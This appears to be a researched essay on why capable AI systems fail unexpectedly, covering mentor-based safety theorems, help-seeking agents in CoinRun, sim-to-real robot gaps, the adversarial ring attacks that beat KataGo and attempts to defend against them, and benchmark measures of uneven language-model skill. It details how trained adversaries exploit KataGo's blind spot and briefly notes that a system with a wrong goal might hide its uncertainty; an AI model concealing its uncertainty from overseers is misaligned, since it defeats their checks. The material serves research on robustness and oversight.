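### What the guarantees depend on

The theorems compare the program with its mentor, so they guarantee safety only to the extent that the mentor is safe. If the mentor has a 0.999 chance of avoiding disaster at each step, a program that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Such a mentor is hardest to find for new kinds of work. A doctor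 can correct a system that reads X-rays, but perhaps no one knows how a newly designed microbe will behave in the open.

The mentor must also answer before the program acts. But people take time to respond, and one expert who covers many systems could receive all their requests at once if the same event confuses them all. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda that collects this work, Plaut suggests that a system should do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives. That works for a program that approves loans, but much less well for one landing an aircraft.

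A theorem from *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), by Liaw and Plaut, does not require a mentor. As Plaut describes it, a trained system can either act or decline, and declining always earns zero. Acting can go arbitrarily badly in unfamiliar situations, but the reward cannot drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. The system can therefore explore outwards from what it knows and stop where the evidence suggests that acting would go badly. The theorem relies on other assumptions, including that situations arrive independently from an unchanging source and that declining is always safe.

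The assumption about familiarity is the most delicate. The algorithm doesn't need to know L or exactly how situations resemble each other, but it must measure exactly how far each new situation is from its nearest precedent. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which would normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations, which nobody has built. The requirement is hard to drop because, without local generalization, a single wrong action could be fatal however familiar the situation looked. The 2024 paper shows that no algorithm can then succeed in general, even if the mentor's policy is simple.

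Requiring the mentor's policy to be learnable is less demanding in theory, since a class of policies can be very large and still have finite dimension. But the guarantees weaken as the dimension grows, and the program must know the class beforehand. The 2024 algorithm also works through a list of candidate policies. For a class with VC dimension 100 and an approximation error of 1%, the upper bound on the list's length is about 10³⁶¹. The paper does not present the algorithm as practical.

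The guarantee also weakens as the number of features describing a situation grows. If ten numbers describe each situation, the 2025 guarantee still allows questions on about 53% of steps in a run of a million, again ignoring constants. The run would need about 10⁴⁴ steps to bring that down to 1%. These are upper limits, and a real system might ask far fewer questions, particularly if it started with a large set of past examples, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

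A theorem of this kind covers every environment that meets its conditions, including ones nobody has thought of, which no set of tests can do. But it cannot establish that a particular hospital meets those conditions, or how large the risk there is. The risk depends on L, and measuring L would require knowing how the probability of disaster changes between similar patients, which nobody observes directly. It is easier to test whether a system can recognise unfamiliar situations, and Plaut has done so with different colleagues.

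### Can programs tell when a situation is unfamiliar?

Plaut's agenda starts from the claim that training can't cover every situation a system will meet. His example is a coffee-making robot that trained on clear worktops and then finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. People can't watch every action of every system to catch mistakes, so he wants systems to notice when they are uncertain and ask for help. He accepts that a system pursuing the wrong goal might hide its uncertainty, so after deployment this approach suits honest failures best.

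Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested asking for help in CoinRun, the platform game in which agents learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. They moved the coin and let the agent request an action from an expert, a second agent that had trained on the altered levels. In one group of methods, the agent asked when its choice of action looked uncertain. These methods did better than never asking, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall. It rarely asked when it came to the misplaced coin, which was the real sign that something had changed.

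The researchers then added an anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary observations look like and flags those that differ. The agent with the detector did better, but only about as well as one that asked for help at random with a fixed probability. Asking at random has the advantage that some requests come early in the level, before the agent has gone wrong.

To test whether requests for help could be better timed, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the altered levels themselves, which would not be possible in a real deployment. Both did much better than the other methods. The controller that received the game's image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal state asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and seemed to be reacting to ledges. The researchers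 suspect that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the CoinRun failure is partly a failure of perception, and no measure of familiarity based on that state could have detected the change.

Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The more sophisticated detectors still did no better than random requests. One of the two best methods asked whenever the agent's most likely action had a low probability. That method had done worse than random requests in the first study, so the ranking seems to depend on how the handover works. The other best method asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked. Plaut notes that this second method works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.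 If the wall killed the character, many requests would come too late.

The weakness appears in more than one game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, across 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more complex methods in several. Results improved substantially in 10 of the 19 when the decisions were made by a controller that had trained with the expert under the test conditions, so better decisions were possible than the methods found. The results may make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the experts were simulated and the researchers left out environments where they could not imitate the test conditions well enough to tune the methods.

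Robot experiments are more encouraging. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) studies robot controllers that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A detector trained on failures from three tasks was tested on three others. It rated an abnormal run as more suspicious than a normal one 94.3% to 97.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. This suggests that signs of trouble can carry over between tasks. But the detector needed recorded failures for training, and there may be none for a disaster that must not happen even once.

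Sometimes a system has no expert to ask, and the best it can do is stop. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues in which 12 language models each carried out 144 simulated tasks using software tools. When the instructions told the models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Only mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Another language model did the scoring, and Plaut acknowledges that the gain may come mostly from the reminder to be careful rather than from quitting. The instruction also helps only when a model can tell that it doesn't know enough, and language models judge their own errors imperfectly.

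## Experiments with robots, simulators and game-playing agents

With a robot or a board-game program, researchers can set the task, change one feature of the world and run the same system again. If it then fails, they know what caused the failure, and they can often check that its goal stayed the same. A familiar example in robotics is a controller that works perfectly in simulation but makes the physical machine crash.

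### Why skill learned in simulation can fail on real equipment

Engineers often train robots in simulation because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage. A controller often performs worse on a physical robot than in simulation, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. The simulator may get the dynamics (how the robot responds to commands) wrong, provide cleaner or better-aligned sensor readings than real sensors do, or leave out the delay between a reading and the movement that follows. A small error from any of these causes can also carry the robot into positions it rarely practised, where its next action is likely to be worse.

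A controller that manages a single number shows how little it takes. Let x be a robot arm's distance from its target in centimetres, with negative values on the far side. At each step the controller reads x and sends a command u, and the arm moves by b times u:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + b\,u, \qquad u = -1.2x$$

Here b is the strength of the motor. In the simulator b is 1, so the next position is x − 1.2x = −0.2x. The arm overshoots slightly, and the error shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. If the real motor is twice as strong, b is 2 and the next position is x − 2.4x = −1.4x. The arm still moves towards the target, but it overshoots and ends up farther away than it started.

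| Step | Position in simulation (b = 1) | Position in reality (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 | −0.2 cm | −1.4 cm |
| 2 | 0.04 cm | 1.96 cm |
| 5 | −0.0003 cm | −5.4 cm |
| 10 | 0.0000001 cm | 28.9 cm |

After ten steps the real arm is about 29 times as far from the target as when it started. Its goal never changed, since every command pushed it towards the target. The only error was the assumption about the motor.

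The change from success to failure is also abrupt. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.2b, so the error shrinks for any b between 0 and about 1.67. At b = 1.6 the error shrinks by 8% per step and the arm still reaches the target, but at b = 1.7 the error grows by 4% per step and the arm swings further and further out. An engineer who tested the controller on a motor 60% stronger than the simulated one would see it succeed, and could easily overestimate the remaining margin.

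Bad sensing causes a failure that is harder to detect. If the camera's reading is off by 3 cm, the controller drives the reading to zero and leaves the arm 3 cm from the target, and nothing in its data shows the error. Delay can destabilize even a controller with the right motor strength. If b is 1 but each command uses the reading from one step earlier, the swings grow by about 10% per step, because the controller is correcting a position that the arm has already left.

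### A drone that beat champions on one track

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), describes Swift, a racing drone that flew through a course of gates using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. The researchers first trained it in simulation. They then recorded flights on the real track, measured how the drone's sensing and movement differed from the simulator's predictions, and trained it further in a simulator that included those differences.

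Swift raced drones against three human champions, won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent's drone, four by hitting a gate and two by flying more slowly. The wins show that engineers can close the gap between simulation and reality for a demanding physical task when they can measure the particular drone and track beforehand.

Kaufmann and colleagues also listed conditions that Swift could not handle. Human pilots can fly on after a crash if the drone still works, but Swift was never trained to recover from one. Human pilots also cope when a change in lighting makes the track look different, whereas the researchers warned that Swift could fail if the track did not look as it had during training. In both cases Swift would still be trying to fly through the gates as fast as possible.

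### Training across many simulators, and what that leaves out

Engineers cannot always measure the real machine accurately, so they also use domain randomisation, which means training across many simulations with different settings. They might vary the robot's weight, the floor's friction, the motors' strength and the lighting. A controller that does well in all of these simulations is more likely to do well in the real world, provided real conditions fall within the simulated range.

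Suppose the robot arm's engineers don't know b but expect it to lie between 0.5 and 2. If the command is u = −kx, k = 0.8 gives the best worst case over that range. The error then shrinks to 60% or less of its size at every step for any b in the range, so the controller works even with the motor that made the original controller fail. But if b is in fact 1, a controller designed for that value would use k = 1 and reach the target in a single step, while the cautious one would still have 20% of its error left after that step.

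Robin Ferede and colleagues found the same trade-off on real drones in 2025. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, they trained a single neural network to fly two quite different racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. They also trained specialist controllers for each drone, varying its simulated physical properties by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. The controllers trained with no variation failed on the real drones. More variation made the controllers more robust but slower, and the shared network was slightly slower than the specialists.

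Randomisation helps only with what the engineers thought to vary, and only as far as they varied it. The cautious arm controller fails if b is 3, when its error grows by 40% per step, the same rate as the original controller's at b = 2. It also fails if somebody wires the motor backwards, because every correction then pushes the arm away from the target. And if the simulations never included a delay, a one-step delay would leave the controller stable at b = 1 but make its error grow by about 26% per step at b = 2, a motor strength it had trained on.

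A controller with a memory can do better. After one move, it can work out b by comparing the command it sent with the distance the arm travelled, then correct its next command, even if the motor runs backwards. But it must make the first move without knowing b, and if the arm is next to something fragile, that move may do permanent damage, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

Ordinary homes vary in far more ways than a race track does, and robots still do badly in them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 AI Index's finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. People wouldn't trust a robot that fails this often with anything important. A system that almost always succeeds is more worrying because people would rely on it, and Go programs are among the best-studied examples.

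### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

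KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces promising moves and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program explores possible continuations before it moves, and researchers measure this search in "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions it examines.

Even the best human players need a head start against KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match, starting each game with a two-stone advantage (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). That advantage is worth about 18 points. Shin told reporters before the match that he chose it because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

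Yet Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, had already used a weakness found by a computer to beat a KataGo program that he had given a nine-stone advantage. With that many extra stones, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. The two results involve different versions and settings of KataGo, but those differences don't come close to explaining the contrast.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. The adversary began as a random network and played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against earlier, weaker versions and moved it to stronger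 ones as it began to win.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by making KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, a few scattered enemy stones stopped its largest territory from counting. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against the version that played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

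The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting.

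More search helped KataGo, but the unpatched version still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. With so few games, the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% would be a very poor result against an adversary that most human amateurs can beat.

For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured, when it was too late to avoid losing.

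### How the error works

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. He suggested that the network has learned to judge whether a group is safe by doing something like starting at one stone, following the group in every direction and counting the eyes and liberties along the way. This works when every path ends. If the group forms a large ring, the path never ends, and the network counts the same liberties again and again.

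Suppose the ring has five liberties and the enemy group it is racing to capture has seven, so the ring is losing. Counting around the ring twice gives it ten liberties, so it appears to be winning comfortably and KataGo does not try to rescue it.

Wu estimated that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. When it miscounts, the ring is often safe anyway. Self-play therefore put very little pressure on the network to learn the harder, correct method.

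Part of Wu's evidence comes from altering positions slightly. KataGo predicts which player will end up owning each point on the board, so he could see which groups it predicted would survive after each change. As he describes in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the large misjudgement appeared when he added a connection that closed the ring, but not when he surrounded other groups or made changes that did not affect the correct outcome. Wang and colleagues found a matching pattern inside the network. Two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without, produced similar activity until a late layer, where a few channels diverged sharply.

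When another forum member asked whether all this was guesswork, Wu answered that it was "Definitely" not proven, though he thought it was likely to be right at a high level. The edits establish what triggers the error, while endless counting is a plausible explanation of what the network does in response.

KataGo's mistake is about as clear a case of honest failure as the experiments offer. The program searches for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and the experimenters can read that estimate. Against a hostile opponent, it kept choosing moves that it rated as winning, but its estimate was wrong. In CoinRun, by contrast, where an agent ran past the coin, researchers could not easily tell whether it had the wrong goal or failed to recognise the coin.

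### Other programs and other players

Other Go programs had the same weakness. Wu wrote in the same thread that he had tested several in about 2020 or 2021, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and that they made the same misjudgements. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary had learned to predict KataGo's moves, and the other programs often replied differently than it predicted.

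People adapted the strategy much better. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and used the method without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each made 100,000 visits per move. Others have since reproduced the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. A contributor to RobertJasiek's thread pointed to a report by an ordinary amateur, ranked 5 kyu, who had also used it successfully.

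These programs came from different developers, so the result is relevant to whether using several suppliers protects against a shared flaw. Here, using several suppliers gave little protection against a person who understood the weakness, but more against an automated attacker tuned to one program.

### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Human players can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether KataGo could learn to do the same. They expected Go to be a favourable case, because on average the programs play far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and defending well does not conflict with playing well.

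KataGo's developers had already tried training on examples of the ring attack. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such an attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

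Tseng and colleagues attacked two later KataGo networks. An adversary using a variant of the ring attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work, reports that it won 27% at 65,536 visits. The developers added examples of this attack to KataGo's training too, but the researchers then beat the May 2024 network with another variant that used a larger, oblong ring.

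They also found an attack that does not use a ring. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, so that games cannot go on forever. The adversary got KataGo to give up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but this rule blocked the recapture. The input to KataGo's network marks every move the rule forbids. The sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

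For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits and kept its defence against all the earlier ones, but it still lost to the next one. The researchers then used less than 5% of KataGo's training compute to train a new adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions. This adversary also learned a ring attack.

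The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and most similar programs use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that this design explains the error, because information about liberties has to spread across the board step by step. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but an adapted ring attack beat it. The original adversary, which had never played against such a network, still won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits.

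| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 network | Ring variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
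| Nine rounds of arms race | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer (a separate program) | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The original adversary won 72% of its games against an undefended KataGo at 10 million visits, whereas a fresh adversary trained after the arms race won only 4% against the defended version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any one fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding it, and suggested that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the weakness. But finding attacks was slow, and took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their arms race.

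The variants that defeated each defence would look to a person like minor changes. The ring is longer, or the group inside it is smaller, and the right response is about as easy to find as before. KataGo apparently learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning to handle rings in general. Wu gave a related reason in 2023, writing that the latest network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. An attacker who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still win, and Wu expected it to take several generations of networks to improve in those earlier positions.

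Some later work has reduced the weakness by changing the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks against the ring adversary, in 720 games from 24 openings. Its project page reports that this hybrid defended better than a purely convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues describe a similar hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. Since the pure transformer also failed, the convolutional design can't be the whole cause, though they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

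### Why self-play did not find the error

With the network's design largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as the likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot. If both sides rate a ring as safe, the opponent has no reason to attack it, so the error loses no games and training doesn't correct it. Wang and colleagues note that an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the real procedure plainly stopped short of that.

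Starting every game from the empty board may make this worse. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), which studies the training method that KataGo follows, cites work by Trudeau and Bowling on how such training gives a program weaker guidance about important positions deep in the game. It also cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that these programs can beat every available opponent without having learned what perfect play requires, particularly when the best move depends on a rare pattern across the whole board.

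If self-play is the cause, other kinds of system may not share the flaw. Language models learn first from human writing, so their gaps probably have other causes. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which may discover such attacks without human help. They also suggest defences that let a program update itself while an attacker tries to learn an exploit. KataGo's network stays fixed during play, so the same attack works again in the next game. By contrast, Shin lost his first game after an unconventional early move made a month of preparation useless, but won the next two within days.

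### How often a rare weakness would matter without an attacker

These experiments show that a system can be far better than any human on average and still make an elementary, game-losing error while rating its position as nearly won. It is much less clear whether this applies to systems that write software or run equipment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues expect open-ended applications to be harder to protect, because Go is so limited. But Go also makes attacks easier, because an attacker can play thousands of practice games against an exact copy of the victim and learn from the score each time. An attacker could not practice on a power grid this way without a very good simulator.

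The win rates are an even poorer guide to how often such errors would occur by chance. An adversary that wins 95.7% of its games has learned to steer every game towards the same kind of position, which may hardly ever arise in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited KataGo's weakness before they did, although enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. Wu had noticed the misjudgement years earlier, but that had not revealed how severe it was.

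Suppose a misjudged ring decided one natural game in 10,000. A tester who ran 1,000 games would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the problem, while users who played a million games would see it about 100 times. This is harmless in a board game, but a system whose errors are permanent could do serious harm this way without an attacker, and how often it did so would depend on how many decisions it made.

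Some weaknesses turn up without anybody looking for them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board. Ladders are taught to beginners and are common enough for developers to notice the problem. KataGo's developers gave its network an input that marks stones an opponent could capture this way. The weakness involving rings of stones lasted longer because rings are rare. A robot's motor strength also changes unintentionally, through wear, a heavier load or a replacement part.

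A system can also bring about its own rare situations. KataGo, not its adversary, built the ring of stones, and its network rated the position as safe after each move. Like the plan search that worried Christiano, KataGo's search favours positions that its network overrates. In self-play, the opponent makes the same error, so it doesn't exploit it. Outside the game, the consequences depend on how the world actually works, so an overrated position could fail without anyone planning it.

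## Benchmark tests of uneven skill in language models

Researchers had to train an adversary to find KataGo's blind spot in Go, a game with one kind of task and one way to win. Language models do thousands of kinds of task, so researchers look for their weaknesses mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program can score. A benchmark score is an average, whereas jagged competence is how far a model's results vary around its average. Measuring that variation requires some way to decide which tasks should be about equally hard.

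Tests of uneven skill usually compare a model's scores on questions that people find equally hard. For example, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which models older than today's correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. An adult from either country would presumably find the questions about their own country easy.

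### Scoring a model against people

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a standard way to make such comparisons. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, define two quantities:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

Here x is the model's score on task i, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats the average person, and it is negative if the model does worse. The researchers limit z to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme score can't dominate the index. The model's z-scores make up its jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index J is their standard deviation. A model that is equally far ahead of people on every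 task has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally far behind on every task.

They illustrate the method with a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

On these figures Gemini became smoother in one generation, because it caught up on the puzzles. But its mathematics score had almost no room to rise. The competition has 15 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, and full marks would give a z-score of only 2.50. A model with full marks on both tests would still have an index of about 0.47. The index can therefore fall because a model's best skill has reached the top of the test, even if that skill is still improving faster than the others. The comparison group was also more expert for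 the mathematics than for the puzzles, which makes the gap look smaller than it would against ordinary adults.

The index is even less informative about a model's worst weakness. Suppose a model is one standard deviation above people at nine skills and three below them at the tenth. Its index is 1.2. A model that is 1.2 above at five skills and 1.2 below at the other five has the same index, though its worst skills are much less weak. If the first model is instead measured on 100 skills, and is one standard deviation above people at 99 of them and three below at the last, its index drops to 0.4. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses the detail of the profile, and for honest failure the most important detail is how weak the model is at its worst skill.

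### Inferring abilities from 19,535 questions

Profiles built from two benchmarks can't describe a general-purpose model. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare a benchmark score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of her attempts, which can't predict her next jump unless we also know the heights of the bar. So they tried to estimate how much each question demands of each of 18 mental abilities.

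The researchers combined questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then rated how much of each ability every question requires, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their ratings barely agreed for attention or remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight because hard questions tend to require many abilities at once and they could not separate the 16 using the data.

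The last step works backwards from which questions a model passed. Let c be the model's level on an ability and D the level a question demands. The margin m is c − D. The researchers combine a question's margins like this:

$$z = \alpha - \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-m_k}\Big)$$

K is the number of abilities the question requires, α is a constant shared by all the models, and a standard S-shaped function turns z into the chance of passing. The formula gives most weight to the smallest margin. Suppose α is 0 and a question requires two abilities, with the model's margin 5 on one and −1 on the other. If strengths simply made up for weaknesses, the average margin of 2 would give the model an 88% chance of passing. Under this formula its chance is 42%.

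Prunty and colleagues profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. The number after each ± in the table is the standard deviation of the estimate.

| Ability | Average of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | 5.59 ± 0.37 | 6.25 ± 0.38 |
| Understanding other people | 4.08 ± 0.42 | 4.79 ± 0.42 |
| Language | 4.02 ± 0.38 | 5.03 ± 0.41 |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 ± 0.38 | 4.90 ± 0.41 |
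| Remembering events | 3.23 ± 0.39 | 2.67 ± 0.18 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 ± 0.19 | 4.25 ± 0.34 |
| Reasoning about how things bring about results | 1.22 ± 0.15 | 1.44 ± 0.12 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.27 ± 0.13 |

Object permanence, which humans acquire in infancy, means knowing that people and things still exist, and can still affect events, when they are out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest and strongest of the six models, was far ahead of the others at planning but no better than average at object permanence. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results describe the skill levels of early 2026.

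The ranking is more reliable than the distances between scores, because the researchers define the levels separately for each ability and do not assume that level 4 in one is as hard as level 4 in another. They designed the scales around the share of adults who could meet each level, but have not yet checked them against human results. An overly strict scale for object permanence would make the models look worse at it than they are.

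Raw results also differ much less than the estimates. The six models passed 59% of the questions that demand factual memory and 46% of those that demand object permanence. Because c is a logarithm, the gap between the two estimates is a ratio of about 200 to 1. Almost every question demands some factual memory, so pass rates alone cannot isolate it, and much of the separation between the two abilities comes from the formula. The researchers chose how much weight the formula gives the weakest ability by testing it on 20 invented models, whose answers they simulated with the same formula. This test shows that the method can recover a model's profile if real models behave as the formula assumes. That assumption is untested, and the ± figures leave out the uncertainty it adds.

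Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees which abilities their work required. The employees seldom chose object permanence or spatial reasoning, perhaps because adults use both without noticing. Employers can assume that every human applicant has such abilities. Someone who used the employees' lists to match a model to a job could easily leave out the ability the model most lacked.

### What the tests leave out

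A benchmark can reveal only weaknesses its designers thought to test. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) looked for abilities missing from the tests that developers report. The title refers to abilities that shape what people do but leave little trace in the text and images used for training. One example is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, because people rarely write down how they noticed they were on the wrong track.

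Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of three models from late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They then had GPT-5.2 sort the benchmarks by the most advanced ability each one tests, using an existing three-tier list. Almost all fell in the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning. Only two clearly reached the top tier, which includes cognitive flexibility, social reasoning and lifelong learning. One required models to discover unfamiliar rules, and the other to deal with customers. The researchers repeated the sorting 50 times to check that it was stable, but this would not catch a mistake that GPT-5.2 made every time. If the sorting is roughly right, developers were improving their models against tests that mostly could not reveal gaps in the top-tier abilities.

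In one example of this gap, the researchers asked leading models of the same period to build a web page for practising three chess endings, each with a checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, including pieces that a user could drag around the board. Most often, though, they set up impossible positions, such as one where it is White's turn and Black is already in check. In one case the code had loaded a chess library that could have detected the error. The researchers expected later models to stop making this mistake, and the example is evidence only about models from late 2025.

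Scores can also overstate a model's skill on the questions a benchmark does contain. If a model has trained on the test questions, a problem called data contamination, it may recall the answers instead of working them out. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination. They also cite evidence that adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems can reduce accuracy significantly, which would not happen if the model had understood the originals. In another study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to do considerable further work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A model may also answer the same question differently next time, which a single run of the test can miss.

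Even an uncontaminated test can't rule out rare failures. If a model passed all 19,535 of Prunty and colleagues' questions, and those questions were a fair sample of its future work, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,500, at the usual 95% confidence level. A system that made a million decisions a day could then fail about 150 times daily. The questions also stop being a fair sample when a system meets something unlike its training.

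Benchmarks also rarely measure the consequences of errors. A medical benchmark normally deducts as many marks for recommending a slightly less effective drug as for recommending a fatal dose. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) distinguishes jobs by whether a model's best or worst performance matters most. A search for a mathematical proof depends on the model's best performance if proofs are easy to check, because one success is enough. When one mistake can do irreversible harm, the model's worst performance matters most, and an average score doesn't measure either.

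### Why the unevenness could last

Researchers can fix a weakness once they know about it, so the danger depends partly on how long new weaknesses keep appearing. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives four reasons to expect AI's abilities to stay uneven. She expects models to improve at most tasks, but at very different speeds, and does not claim that any task is permanently out of reach.

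**Some results are hard to verify.** Reinforcement learning depends on scoring each attempt. A program can check a calculation or run code at once, so models can practise mathematics and programming on an enormous scale. Nobody can score a business strategy until years later, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. Toner also mentions arranging summer camps for several children, which is not intellectually difficult but has no obvious reward signal.

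This cause is especially important for honest failure because it also makes errors hard to notice. If developers cannot tell good answers from bad ones during training, users will probably struggle to do so afterwards.

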